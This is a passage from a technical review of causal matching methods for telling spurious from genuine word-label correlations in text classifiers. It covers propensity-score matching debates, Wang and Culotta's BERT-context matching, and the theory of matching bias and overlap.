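The results also depended on the limit τ and on regularisation, a penalty that keeps a regression's coefficients small so that the model doesn't fit chance patterns in the training data. Austin's *Optimal caliper widths for propensity-score matching* (2011) is the usual guide to the limit, which statisticians call a caliper. Paul took two values from it, 0.2 for continuous data and 0.8 for binary data such as the presence of words. In an early study that Austin recounts, matching on one continuous confounder removed 99 percent of the bias it caused with a limit of 0.2 standard deviations, but only 74 percent with a limit of 1.

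Paul found that the best limit depended on the regularisation. The stronger the regularisation, the better tighter limits worked, and with the moderate regularisation he came to recommend, removing the limit made the results much worse. Averaging over all levels of regularisation was misleading, because it made looser limits look better and no limit seem best. He settled on moderate regularisation with τ = 2, which is still ten times Austin's figure for continuous data.

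He doesn't explain the interaction. One possibility is that a weakly regularised regression with thousands of words predicts almost perfectly which training documents contain the tested word. Scores then cluster near 0 and 1, so few documents have close partners and a strict limit discards most of the data. Stronger regularisation pulls the scores together, so enough pairs remain even with a strict limit.

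### The case against matching on propensity scores

Two years after Paul's paper, King and Nielsen (2019) argued in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching* that researchers should stop pairing units by propensity score. They compare two experimental designs. In a fully blocked experiment, researchers pair patients who are identical on every measured covariate and toss a coin within each pair. In a completely randomised experiment, they toss a coin for each patient separately, so the two groups are alike only on average. Matching directly on the covariates imitates the blocked design, but matching on the propensity score can imitate only the randomised one, because units with equal scores may have different covariates.

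So far this only reduces precision, but tightening the limit does harm. Once all the remaining units have similar scores, discarding the worst pairs amounts to discarding pairs at random, which makes the groups less alike. In King and Nielsen's smallest example, each group consists of one man and one woman. If one person is kept at random from each group, half the time a man is matched with a woman. King and Nielsen call this the propensity score matching paradox, because stricter matching leads to worse balance.

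They showed this with simulated data that had two covariates and a true effect of 2. After matching, they estimated the effect with 512 different regression models. Tightening the limit first brought the estimates closer together, then spread them apart again, and the largest estimate moved further from the true effect. When they matched on Mahalanobis distance instead, which measures how far apart two units' covariates are after allowing for their variances and correlations, the estimates kept converging. In two published datasets, on civic education in Kenya and on cuts in foreign aid, balance worsened from the first tightening onwards.

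Jann (2017), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Be Used for Matching*, had already replied to a draft, agreeing that random discarding does harm. He attributed the harm mostly to one-to-one matching without replacement, which discards good matches. A researcher can instead compare each treated unit with the average of all untreated units that have similar scores. In Jann's simulations with Swiss census data, the choice of matching algorithm affected precision much more than the choice between scores and distances. He advised against using propensity scores for pair matching, which is the method Paul used.

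Wan (2024), in *Propensity Score Matching*, denies that the paradox is a real problem, because differences between partners with equal scores arise by chance in both directions and cancel over many pairs. King and Nielsen measured these differences as absolute distances, which can't cancel, and they reported the largest of 512 estimates, which would be biased under any design. Wan simulated 5,000 datasets of 1,500 units each. With a limit of 0.2 standard deviations or less, the signed differences averaged about zero, and even regressions that left out confounders gave nearly unbiased estimates.

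Other replies take a middle position. Ripollone, Huybrechts and colleagues studied American insurance claims in *Implications of the propensity score matching paradox in pharmacoepidemiology* (2018). Fukui's *Evaluating Different Covariate Balancing Methods* (2023) reports that they found balance worsened with extreme pruning, but that the limits in common use stopped well short of that point. Fukui's own simulations produced the same deterioration with Mahalanobis distance and with another of King and Nielsen's preferred methods. In *Propensity score analysis* (2020), Guo, Fraser and Chen could not conclude that the alternatives removed more bias. *Examining the Efficacy of Coarsen Exact Matching* (2026) still describes applied researchers as widely doubtful of propensity matching.

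For Paul's method, the paradox in its strict form is probably a minor worry, because his preferred limit was so loose that it can't have discarded many pairs. A bigger worry follows from Wan's defence, because chance differences cancel only over many pairs, and Paul tested words that occurred in as few as 0.5 percent of documents. In the half of the doctor reviews he used for training, that is about 50 documents. With 50 pairs, a typical covariate differs between the two sides by about 0.2 standard deviations by chance, twice the 0.1 that Wan gives as the usual rule of thumb for acceptable balance. With 5,000 pairs, the difference is 0.02. The method is therefore much better suited to common words than to names like "Spielberg", which few reviews mention.

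### Matching on fewer dimensions

Paul suggested an alternative that needs less computation: pairing documents by the similarity of their contents. Shan, Foulds and Pan (2020) adopted this approach in *Causal Feature Selection with Dimension Reduction for Interpretable Text Classification*, citing King and Nielsen's criticism. They worried that similarity computed over thousands of separate words is mostly noise, so they compressed each document before matching.

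To test a word, the method removes it from the data and reduces each document's remaining features to a short row of K numbers. It then pairs each document that contained the word with the most similar document that did not, provided their similarity exceeds a set minimum. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two rows, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Unlike a partner chosen by propensity score, this partner should resemble the original document in content. Finally, the method applies McNemar's test, for which the paper prints the same formula as Paul, and keeps the words with small p-values.

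Shan and colleagues tried several forms of compression. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted combinations of features that capture most of the variation between documents, and sparse PCA uses only a few features in each combination. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) describes a document by its mix of topics.

Nobody knows for certain which word correlations in real reviews are genuine, so the first test used artificial data in which the answer was fixed in advance. Each of 50 datasets had 500 samples, 250 with the tested feature and a near-copy of each without it. Fifty hidden variables generated 100 visible features. These features and the tested feature affected the label, while another 2,900 features were pure noise. Each method's score was the probability that it ranked the tested feature above a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so guessing would score 0.5.

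| How the samples were paired | Probability of the right order |
|---|---|
| Each sample with its true twin | 0.78 |
| Nearest neighbour after sparse PCA, 50 dimensions | 0.68 |
| Nearest neighbour after ordinary PCA, 50 dimensions | 0.62 |
| Propensity score | 0.55 |
| Nearest neighbour after sparse PCA, 10 dimensions | 0.54 |
| Nearest neighbour on the raw features | 0.52 |

Matching on the raw features was barely better than guessing, and compressing them closed more than half of the gap between raw features and perfect twins. But the best result required 50 dimensions, the same as the number of hidden variables built into the data. With ten dimensions, most of the benefit disappeared, and in real text the right number is unknown. Even perfect twins produced the wrong order more than a fifth of the time, so better matching alone would not make the test reliable with 250 pairs.

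The gains nearly vanished on real film reviews. Shan and colleagues used small training samples, where selecting words should help most. With 400 reviews, LDA matching reached an F1 of 0.655, compared with 0.651 for both propensity matching and a classifier that used every word. With 800 reviews, the figures were 0.701, 0.699 and 0.699. They report these differences as statistically significant, but the test set contained only 100 reviews, so one more correct answer would have raised accuracy by 0.01, several times the gain. With 1,000 reviews, the differences were no longer significant. LDA matching gained more when the task was to predict whether a president's approval rating rose after a State of the Union address, scoring 0.783 against 0.721 for propensity matching, but that collection had only 54 speeches.

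The evidence from the selected words is also mixed. For films, the top positive words from LDA matching were "great", "love", "pleasure" and "enjoy", followed by "hollywood", which looks spurious. The top negative words from propensity matching included "thriller" and "monster". But when the researchers sorted each method's top 100 film words with a psychological dictionary, 19.6 percent of the propensity words concerned emotion, compared with 18.1 percent of the LDA words and 13.1 percent of the words from a regression without matching. The evidence that either method sorts words correctly is indirect, because neither Paul nor Shan and colleagues asked people to judge which words were spurious. Wang and Culotta later did this for words matched on short contexts.

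## How does matching on sentence context sort words?

Wang and Culotta avoided matching whole documents by comparing only the few words on either side of the tested word. Paul ranked words by a statistical test on the paired labels, whereas Wang and Culotta fed the label differences, along with measures of how close the matches were, into a word classifier. This model labels words, rather than texts, as spurious or genuine. They trained it on words that people had sorted by hand, so they could also check its output against human judgement.

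They applied the method only to single sentences and tweets, where one word can determine the label. In *UNMASK*, a set of film-review sentences averaged 19 tokens (words or pieces of words), and nearly all the top surface patterns for the set were lists of single evaluative words such as "terrific" and "awful".

### From a candidate word to an estimate

Wang and Culotta first fitted a bag-of-words logistic regression to each dataset and took every word with a coefficient above 1 in magnitude as a candidate. For a collection of tweets, they lowered the threshold to 0.7, which gave a similar number of candidates. A coefficient of 0.7 still means that each occurrence of the word doubles the odds of the label.

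Wang and Culotta then took each sentence containing a candidate word w, deleted w, and kept up to five words on either side of the gap. A pre-trained BERT model turned each context into an embedding, a row of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. Each of BERT's layers produces a row for every token. They joined the rows from the last four layers end to end, as BERT's developers recommend, which gives 4 × 768, or 3,072, numbers per token in the standard version of BERT. They don't specify how they combined the rows of several tokens into one, although averaging is common.

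The match similarity of two contexts is the cosine similarity of their embeddings, u and v:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Write s[ŵ] for sentence s with the word w removed. The counterfactual match of s is the sentence s* whose context is most similar, among all sentences s′ that don't contain w:

s* = argmax over s′ of sim(s[ŵ], s′[ŵ′])

The matched sentence has a gap too, left by another word, w′. The paper gives no restriction on w′, but a follow-up, *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020), requires it to be a word with a large coefficient. If the same requirement applies here, the method compares "refreshing" with other strongly predictive words, such as "dull" or "superb", rather than with neutral ones such as "long".

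The estimated effect of w is the average label difference over the N sentences that contain it:

τ_w = (1/N) Σ (y_s − y_s*)

With labels of 1 and −1, a pair contributes 2 if the sentence with w is positive and its match is negative, −2 in the opposite case, and 0 if the labels agree. Half of τ_w is therefore the share of positive labels among sentences with w minus the share among their matches. Because τ_w is an ATT, contexts in which nobody would write "refreshing" don't affect the estimate for that word.

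Wang and Culotta, unlike Paul, gave every sentence a match, however poor, and let one sentence be the match for many others. This avoids discarding data, but τ_w then averages good and bad comparisons with equal weight.

### Some of the published pairs

The paper prints five pairs of contexts from film reviews, each with a positive sentence on the left. Four of them show what the method does well and where it can go wrong.

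| Tested word | Context with the word | Matched context | Label of match | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refreshing | it's **refreshing** to see a movie that | it's **rare** to see a movie that | −1 | 2 |
| spielberg | smoothly under the direction of **spielberg** | it works under the direction of **kevin** | 1 | 0 |
| cinema | refreshingly different slice of asian **cinema** | an interesting slice of **history** | 1 | 0 |
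| fun | cast has a lot of **fun** with the material | comedy with a lot of **unfunny** | −1 | 2 |

The "spielberg" pair works as intended because both contexts express approval, one through "smoothly" and the other through "it works". The name changes while the praise stays roughly constant, and the label stays positive. Wang and Culotta reason that if most pairs for "spielberg" look like this one, the name is probably spurious. The "cinema" pair is similar, with "refreshingly different" in one context and "interesting" in the other.

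They interpret the "refreshing" pair as evidence that "refreshing" makes a sentence positive while "rare" makes it negative. But "rare" isn't a negative word. A sentence that begins "it's rare to see a movie that" could continue with "gets everything right" or "gets everything wrong", and the context stops five words after the gap, before either ending. The negative label probably comes from the missing part. The label applies to the whole sentence, but the matching uses at most ten words of it, so anything further away can act as an unmeasured confounder. A wider window would capture more of the sentence but make close matches harder to find.

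### A worked example

Suppose words A and B each occur in five sentences, four positive and one negative. We can't tell the words apart by counting labels. The table gives an invented match for each sentence.

| Sentence | Label | Match for A | Similarity | Difference | Match for B | Similarity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | − | 0.95 | 2 | + | 0.92 | 0 |
| 2 | + | − | 0.90 | 2 | + | 0.90 | 0 |
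| 3 | + | + | 0.60 | 0 | − | 0.40 | 2 |
| 4 | + | − | 0.85 | 2 | + | 0.88 | 0 |
| 5 | − | − | 0.70 | 0 | − | 0.65 | 0 |

For word A, the differences add up to 6, so the estimated effect is 6/5 = 1.2. For word B, they add up to 2, so the estimated effect is 2/5 = 0.4. A looks genuine and B looks spurious, although B's estimate isn't zero.

B's entire effect comes from its third pair, whose contexts have a similarity of only 0.40. Weighting each difference by its similarity, and dividing by the total similarity, reduces the influence of such pairs:

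A: 2 × (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85) / 4.00 = 1.35

B: 2 × 0.40 / 3.75 = 0.21

The weighting widens the gap between the two words' effects from 0.8 to 1.14. Keeping only the three closest matches for each word would widen it to 2, with an effect of 2 for A and 0 for B. Wang and Culotta compute both a weighted effect and an effect over the five closest matches. They don't specify whether they divide the weighted effect by the total similarity. Dividing by the number of pairs instead would give 1.08 for A and 0.16 for B.

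Five pairs are too few for a firm conclusion. The standard error of the unweighted estimate, a measure of how much it would vary between samples, is about 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, so the difference of 0.8 between the two estimates could easily arise by chance.

### Why the effect alone was not enough

Wang and Culotta found that genuine words such as "masterpiece" and spurious ones such as "spielberg" can have very similar estimated effects. But among the eight film-review words they compared, the average similarity of matches was higher for the genuine words.

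A little algebra shows how this can happen. Let p be the share of positive labels among the sentences containing the word, and q the share among their matches. Then

τ_w = 2(p − q)

If a spurious word has good matches, q is close to p and the effect is close to zero. But if its matches are no better than random sentences, q is about one half, because all the datasets contain equal numbers of both labels. The effect is then about 2p − 1, the raw correlation that matching was supposed to correct. Wang and Culotta mention that some spurious words appear in 20 positive texts and a few negative ones. With three negative texts, p is 0.87 and random matches give an effect of about 0.74.

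A genuine word can get the same figure from excellent matches. If half of the words that replace "enjoyable" are favourable and half unfavourable, q is again about one half, so the two words have equal effects even though only one was matched well. Every candidate word has a large coefficient, so p tends to be far from one half for all of them, and poor matching makes nearly all of them look genuine.

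Wang and Culotta therefore calculated several features for each word, including the estimated effect, and trained the word classifier to combine them.

| Kind of feature | What it contains | Uses text labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Overall match quality | mean, maximum and standard deviation of the similarities; similarities of the five closest matches | no |
| Match quality by label | similarity of the closest positive sentence and of the closest negative one | yes |
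| Effect | the average effect, the similarity-weighted effect, and the effect over the five closest matches | yes |
| Initial classifier | the word's coefficient | yes |
| Difference in meaning | the average difference between the embeddings of the original and matched texts, its three largest dimensions, and the maximum in each dimension | no |

The closest positive and closest negative sentences contain information that the average effect loses. If "wonderful" is good evidence for a positive label, the data may well contain a nearly identical sentence without it that has a negative label. For "spielberg", the closest negative sentence should be less similar, because changing the name alone doesn't make a sentence negative. In the invented example, the closest negative match for A has a similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.65 for B. In their follow-up, Wang and Culotta built a separate method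 called "closest opposite match" on this idea.

### Training a classifier on words

The word classifier is also a logistic regression, but its examples are words instead of texts. Wang and Culotta first standardised every feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation above the average word. Training then finds the coefficients that best reproduce the human labels.

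To get those labels, two annotators applied Wang and Culotta's definition of a genuine correlation to each word in a selected set. They agreed on 96 percent of the words, and most of the disagreements concerned slang and abbreviations. If both had labeled words at random, calling about two thirds of them genuine as in the final labels for film reviews, they would have agreed on 55 percent.

High agreement shows that the annotators applied the same rule, but not that the rule correctly predicts how changing a word would affect a sentence's label, since nobody edited the sentences and collected new labels. The annotators also gave each word a single verdict for a whole dataset, even words like "joke" whose status varies between sentences. In the follow-up, Wang and Culotta acknowledged that a similar set of labels was somewhat subjective, and they held a training round to resolve disagreements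 before two students labelled the words. The students also agreed on 96 percent of the words.

A dictionary of positive and negative words would take less work than matching, but it can miss words specific to a collection. Wang and Culotta combined two dictionaries with 7,802 entries in all and found that "typo" was missing, although it is a clear complaint in an e-book review. Sentiment is also a poor guide to toxicity, since a word like "unhappy" is negative but harmless.

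### Four datasets

Two of the four datasets concern sentiment and two concern toxicity. The IMDB data consists of sentences from film reviews, each labelled for sentiment. The Kindle data comes from Amazon reviews of e-books. Wang and Culotta kept sentences of 5 to 40 words that contained a sentiment keyword and labelled them positive if the review had four or five stars and negative if it had one or two.

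They treated the Wikipedia comments similarly, keeping sentences with words that an initial classifier associated with toxicity. They labelled a sentence toxic if at least 70 percent of the raters had found the comment toxic, and non-toxic if no more than half had, and discarded the rest. The tweets, which human raters had labelled, came from a search for keywords in HateBase, a database of hate speech terms. In the toxicity datasets, the annotators judged only words that correlated with the toxic label, whereas in the reviews they judged both positive and negative words.

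| | IMDB | Kindle | Toxic comments | Toxic tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 10,662 | 20,232 | 15,216 | 6,774 |
| Candidate words | 366 | 270 | 329 | 341 |
| Matched sentences | 8,882 | 24,882 | 8,414 | 9,224 |
| Matched sentences per candidate | 24 | 92 | 26 | 27 |
| Words labelled spurious | 90 | 119 | 40 | 72 |
| Words labelled genuine | 174 | 100 | 73 | 45 |
| AUC, same dataset | 0.776 | 0.657 | 0.823 | 0.686 |
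| AUC, trained on the related dataset | 0.741 | 0.699 | 0.726 | 0.744 |

Wang and Culotta say that 200 to 300 labelled words are enough to train a useful word classifier. The two review datasets fall within that range, with 264 and 219 labels, but the two toxicity datasets had only 113 and 117.

### How well the classifier sorted the words

To test the classifier within a dataset, Wang and Culotta split the labelled words into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested every word. They measured AUC, which is how often the classifier scores a genuine word above a spurious one. AUC ranged from 0.657 for Kindle reviews to 0.823 for toxic comments, so the classifier misordered about one pair in three for Kindle and fewer than one in five for the comments.

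These results are more impressive than they look, because the test contained only candidate words, all of which the initial classifier relied on heavily. Distinguishing "wonderful" from words with no correlation to the label, such as "the", would have been much easier.

Wang and Culotta ran a second experiment to test whether people would need to label new words for each dataset. They trained the word classifier on one review dataset and tested it on the other, and did the same with comments and tweets. The results ranged from 0.699 to 0.744. When they trained it on Kindle words and applied it to film reviews, it correctly gave "culture", "spielberg", "russian" and "cinema" high probabilities of being spurious, and gave "refreshing", "heartbreaking", "wonderful" and "fun" lower ones. Its classifications of "unique" and "ages" differed from the annotators'.

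This transfer is plausible because most of the features describe the matching rather than the subject matter. A classifier that has learned to give more weight to effects from close matches can do the same for books and films. But both transfers were between datasets with the same task. Wang and Culotta didn't report whether a classifier trained on reviews could sort words in toxic comments, which would have been a stronger test of how general the features are.

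Their description of the transfer results conflicts with their own table. They write that the loss of accuracy is limited except for tweets, where the score is 6 percent worse, and they blame the tweets' poor writing. In the table, the score for tweets rises from 0.686 to 0.744, and the large fall is for comments, from 0.823 to 0.726. Either the text has the direction wrong or the table has the two tweet scores swapped.

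The small number of labelled words also makes some of these differences hard to interpret. By a common approximation, the standard error of the within-dataset AUC is about 0.03 for IMDB, 0.04 for Kindle and for comments, and 0.05 for tweets. The apparent gains from transfer, 0.042 for Kindle and 0.058 for tweets, are each about one standard error and could be due to chance. The drop of 0.097 for comments is less likely to be due to chance.

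### Rare words, inherited labels and other sources of error

Wang and Culotta attribute many of the mistakes to small samples, since some genuine words occur too rarely for the method to find good matches. Rarity also makes the estimated effect less precise. If half of a word's pairs differ by 2 and the other half by 0, the standard error of τ_w is 1/√N, which is 0.45 with 5 sentences, 0.20 with 24 and 0.10 with 92. A rare word can easily have an estimated effect of 0.5 when its true effect is zero.

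Rarity also affects the similarity features. A word with 100 matches will usually have a higher top similarity than a word with ten, even if both occur in equally ordinary contexts. The similarities of its five closest matches will usually be higher too. These features therefore partly measure how common a word is, which makes rare genuine words harder to identify as genuine.

Sample size can't explain the differences between datasets, however. Kindle had 92 matched sentences per candidate word, more than three times as many as any other dataset, but the lowest AUC within its own data. This may be because its genuine words are less obvious. The Kindle words that the classifier ranked as most clearly genuine included "returned" and "halfway", presumably because readers write that they returned a book or gave up halfway through. Such words express a judgement only indirectly and can also describe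 events in a plot.

Another possible reason is that Kindle sentences inherited the labels of whole reviews. The manual check found 16 wrong labels in 500 sentences, or 3.2 percent. If such errors are random, they shrink the average effect by a factor of 1 − 2 × 0.032, or 0.936, so a true effect of 1.2 would appear as 1.12. This is too small to account for the low AUC. Errors that cluster around particular words could do more damage. Readers might, for instance, use "but" or "although" mostly in sentences that depart from their overall verdict. (The follow-up reports exactly the same result, 484 correct labels out of 500, for sentences from film reviews, which is either a coincidence or the same check reported twice.)

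Inherited labels may be a bigger problem for the toxic comments, for which Wang and Culotta report no such check. A long comment can be toxic because of one insult. If another sentence in it mentions a group without insulting them, and the group's name is a keyword, that sentence enters the data with a toxic label. Matching can't correct the mistake because the insult is in a different sentence, so identity terms would look like more genuine signs of toxicity than they are.

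### What does match similarity measure?

In the word classifier for IMDB, mean match similarity had a coefficient of 1.3 and the estimated effect had a coefficient of 0.8. With other features fixed, an increase of one standard deviation in mean match similarity multiplied a word's odds of being genuine by 3.7, and an increase of one standard deviation in the estimated effect multiplied them by 2.2. Wang and Culotta conclude that the quality of close matches is "viable evidence of genuine features".

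Exact comparisons between these coefficients are risky, because several features measure nearly the same thing and a logistic regression can split the weight between them in many ways. The effect is also negative for a genuine negative word such as "horrible", so a single positive coefficient makes sense for both positive and negative words only if Wang and Culotta reversed the sign for negative words or used absolute values. The paper doesn't mention doing either. Still, it is surprising that similarity matters so much, because mean similarity doesn't depend on the labels. Reversing the label of every film review would leave each word's mean similarity unchanged.

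The closeness of a match could help sort words for two reasons. First, closer matches may provide a better comparison, which makes the estimated effect more trustworthy. Second, evaluative words tend to occur in generic contexts. Thousands of reviewers write "this was a … book" or "it's … to see a movie that", and almost any evaluative adjective fits the gap. Names and subject words occur in more specific phrases, such as "slice of asian cinema", which have fewer close neighbours. Similarity would then identify evaluative words, which annotators would tend to call genuine, whether or not the matching had revealed anything about their effects.

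The form of the word classifier supports the second explanation. Very close matches with no change in the label should be strong evidence that a word is spurious, just as a well-run trial that finds no difference is strong evidence that a drug doesn't work. But a logistic regression adds its features together, so high similarity pushes a word towards "genuine" whatever its effect. For a name whose matches are one standard deviation closer than average and whose effect is one standard deviation below average, the two published coefficients alone give 1.3 − 0.8 = 0.5, which multiplies the odds that the name is genuine by 1.6. The weighted effect and the effect over the five closest matches may partly correct this, because they combine similarity with the label differences.

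Scores in Wang and Culotta's follow-up, which used the same kind of embedding, show how much generic contexts can raise similarity. "Fantastic film" and "Terrible film" scored 1.00 because removing the adjectives leaves the same single word, which provides almost no context to control for. Other scores are hard to reconcile with how similar the contexts look. "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book" scored 0.977, whereas "It was a boring read" and "The book was great and long" scored 0.998.

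The choice of embedding also affects which contexts count as similar. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* that spurious correlations can make unrelated words cluster together in the embedding space. Wang and Culotta used a pre-trained BERT model, which had not learned from the review labels. If they had first trained it to classify the reviews, two contexts might have seemed similar only because they tended to have the same label.

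If similarity mainly detects evaluative words, the classifier should mislabel spurious words as genuine when they occur in generic contexts, and genuine words as spurious when they occur in specific ones. One word, "definitely", fits the first pattern. The classifier rated it among the most clearly genuine words for Kindle, but Wang, Shu and Culotta (2021), in *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality*, gave it as an example of a spurious sentiment word. In that later study they went back to labelling words by hand, explaining that the automatic methods generally worked well but each had drawbacks.

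A single word proves little, but existing data would allow better tests. The simplest is to train the word classifier twice, once with only the features that ignore the labels and once with all the features. If the AUC hardly changes, the estimated effects contribute little. Wang and Culotta made the opposite comparison and report, without giving figures, that effects alone sorted words less accurately than effects combined with the other features. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) found on the same four datasets that the additional features helped with toxicity but not with reviews (*Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations*).

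A researcher could also add the product of similarity and effect to the classifier as a feature. If close matches matter because they make the effect more reliable, the product should be useful and similarity on its own should get much less weight.

"Film" and "movie" would make good control words. They are nearly interchangeable and both occur in very generic contexts, but in the follow-up's data "film" correlated with high ratings and "movie" with low ones. Their coefficients may be too small to make them candidate words, but the matching works for any word. Both should have close matches and effects near zero. If a word classifier labeled them genuine, it would be relying on the generic contexts.

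The most direct test would be to delete each candidate word from a sample of sentences and let a language model fill the gap, much as Joshi and colleagues did for other features. Readers who didn't know which version was the original would then label both. The share of sentences whose label changed would measure each word's effect without relying on matching or on the annotators' opinion of the word. Researchers could then compare adjectives only with other adjectives, and names only with other names. If words with closer matches changed the label more often within each type, similarity would be evidence of a word's effect. If the relationship disappeared, similarity would only be distinguishing adjectives from names, which a part-of-speech tagger can do without matching.

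## When does the data contain good enough matches?

Wang and Culotta gave every sentence its nearest match, but the nearest match can still be far away. Write μ₀(x) for the share of positive labels among sentences that have context x and lack the tested word. Matching ought to compare sentence i with a sentence whose context is Xᵢ, but it uses one whose context is X_m(i). Over the n sentences that contain the word, this substitution adds an error of

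(1/n) Σᵢ [μ₀(Xᵢ) − μ₀(X_m(i))]

This error is the matching bias. It is zero if the matched contexts are identical or differ only in ways unrelated to the label. Otherwise, the individual errors may not cancel out. For example, if reviewers mention Spielberg mostly in positive sentences, sentences without his name are rarest among the most positive ones, so the closest match tends to be slightly less positive. Part of the raw correlation then remains in the estimate.

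### How slowly matches improve with more data

If N sentences are evenly spaced along a line of length 1, neighbours are about 1/N apart. If they fill a unit square, neighbours are about 1/√N apart, and in k dimensions the distance is about N^(−1/k). Abadie and Imbens (2006) proved in *Large Sample Properties of Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects* that matching bias can shrink as slowly as N^(−1/k), where k is the number of continuous covariates, such as the coordinates of an embedding. The table shows how much of the original distance remains when the data grows a hundredfold, for example from 10,000 sentences to a million.

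| Continuous covariates | Distance remaining |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 50 | 91% |
| 3,072 | 99.9% |

The same hundredfold increase in data cuts ordinary sampling error to 10 percent, however many covariates there are. So with many covariates, more data can produce a narrow confidence interval around the wrong value. Under smoother conditions the average bias falls as N^(−2/k), but with 50 covariates the hundredfold increase still leaves 83 percent of the bias.

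The last row of the table, which corresponds to one of Wang and Culotta's BERT embeddings, is too pessimistic. The coordinates of an embedding are correlated, so real contexts probably occupy far fewer than 3,072 dimensions. The actual number is unknown, and even with ten, matches would improve slowly as the data grows. Matching on the words themselves doesn't avoid this problem. In theory, covariates with a fixed set of values don't slow convergence, but Abadie and Imbens note that in small samples they cause the same bias whenever exact matches are missing.

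Matching is easier for word tests because an ATT needs matches only for the sentences that contain the word, and these can come from the much larger number that don't. If the number of sentences without the word grows as the r-th power of the number with it, the bias becomes negligible relative to the sampling error when r is greater than k/2, where k is the number of covariates. In the IMDB data, the average candidate word had 24 matched sentences and roughly 10,600 sentences without the word. Since 10,600 is about 24 to the power of 2.9, this would allow for five covariates, as a rough guide. But the bias would be negligible partly because an estimate from 24 sentences is so noisy that even a moderate bias is small by comparison.

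Using several matches per sentence reduces the noise. With a single covariate, the variance exceeds the theoretical minimum by up to 50 percent with one match and by up to 10 percent with five. But the fifth-nearest context is further away than the nearest, so the bias grows.

### When the context gives the word away

Matching on more of the text leaves less room for a hidden confounder, but it also makes the tested word easier to guess. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes this as a tension between the two basic assumptions, no unmeasured confounding and overlap. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, worked out how severe it is. They studied strict overlap, which keeps every propensity score e(X) a fixed distance η from 0 and 1:

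η ≤ e(X) ≤ 1 − η

Researchers need this margin because a score below 1 can still be too extreme. At a score of 0.99, one sentence lacks the word for every 99 that contain it, and that one sentence's label has to stand in for 99 missing labels.

Suppose that half of the texts contain the word and that, within each group, the p covariates are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. If all the propensity scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, the theorem implies that the two groups' means can differ by at most 2.67/√p on average. That is 0.27 standard deviations for 100 covariates and 0.05 for 3,072. With thousands of covariates, the groups would therefore need nearly equal means on the typical covariate even before matching. This is because each small difference helps predict whether the word is present, and thousands of independent differences would together push the propensity scores close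 to 0 or 1. Correlated covariates mostly repeat the same information, so the limit is looser for embeddings.

The margin also limits how well a classifier can predict from the context whether the word is present. If all the scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, no classifier can do this with more than 90 percent accuracy. Overall accuracy is a poor test for a rare word, since always guessing "absent" would be right nearly every time. But an ATT needs only the upper limit, which means that a classifier can't be right about more than 90 percent of the contexts it picks out as containing the word. An analyst can therefore train a model to guess which contexts had "Spielberg" in the gap. If the model picks out a sizeable set of contexts as containing the word and is right about 99 percent of them, those sentences have almost nothing to compare them with.

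Analysts often drop such texts, a practice called trimming. D'Amour and colleagues showed that trimming can remove most of the data. The share of texts with scores between 0.1 and 0.9 is at most the error rate of the best possible classifier divided by 0.1. If an analyst draws equal numbers of texts with and without a word, and the best classifier errs on 2 percent of them, at most 20 percent remain after trimming, and the estimate describes only those texts.

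In text, the same words can both remove confounding and destroy overlap. Consider the invented sentence "After Jaws and E.T., Spielberg returns with another crowd-pleaser". The two titles indicate what kind of film-maker the reviewer has in mind, which helps to control for the quality of the films. But they also leave Spielberg as the only name that fits. Without them, "returns with another crowd-pleaser" would have plenty of matches but would control for less. BERT may make the problem worse, because it is trained to guess hidden words from the words around them, so its embeddings probably contain a good deal of information about the missing word.

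Some clues, such as "Los" before "Angeles", are useless as controls because they predict the word but have no bearing on whether a review is positive. Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen (2020), in *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching*, warn that conditioning on such text can amplify the bias from any unmeasured confounder. Conditioning removes harmless variation in who uses the word, so the unmeasured confounder accounts for more of the variation that is left.

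### Keeping only what predicts the label

One remedy is to discard the clues that help predict the word but not the label. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, developed it for attributes of a whole text, such as the politeness of an email. The full text determines whether an email is polite, so a propensity score based on the full text is always 0 or 1. Deleting a single word from its context avoids this, but the score can still be close to 0 or 1, as in the Spielberg sentence.

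Their method first trains a language model to predict the outcome of each text X twice, once as though the text had the attribute and once as though it didn't. It then estimates the propensity score from these two predictions alone, Q(1, X) and Q(0, X), instead of from the text, and uses the score to correct errors in the predictions. Applied to "Angeles", the method could compare "a detective in Los Angeles" with "a detective in Chicago", because the city doesn't affect the predicted label and so "Los" is no longer part of the comparison.

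The approach makes three assumptions. First, the text must contain every common cause of the attribute and the outcome, in parts that can in principle be separated from those that reflect only the attribute. Second, overlap must hold once the parts that reflect only the attribute are removed. Third, readers must perceive the attribute as the writer intended, which is not a problem when the attribute is the presence of a word. The method also depends on extrapolation, because Q(0, X) is a prediction for a version of the text that may never occur in the data.

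Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music, using simulated outcomes so that they knew the true effect to be 0 or 1. Across eight settings, the average error ranged from 0.002 to 0.114, compared with 0.076 to 0.563 for the predictions without the correction. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true effect only 57 to 87 percent of the time, although the intervals from the predictions alone almost never did. The method may not fully solve the problem, since Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, found that the method's language model could still encode the attribute and that adjusting for simple word counts worked better.

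### When the context is too narrow

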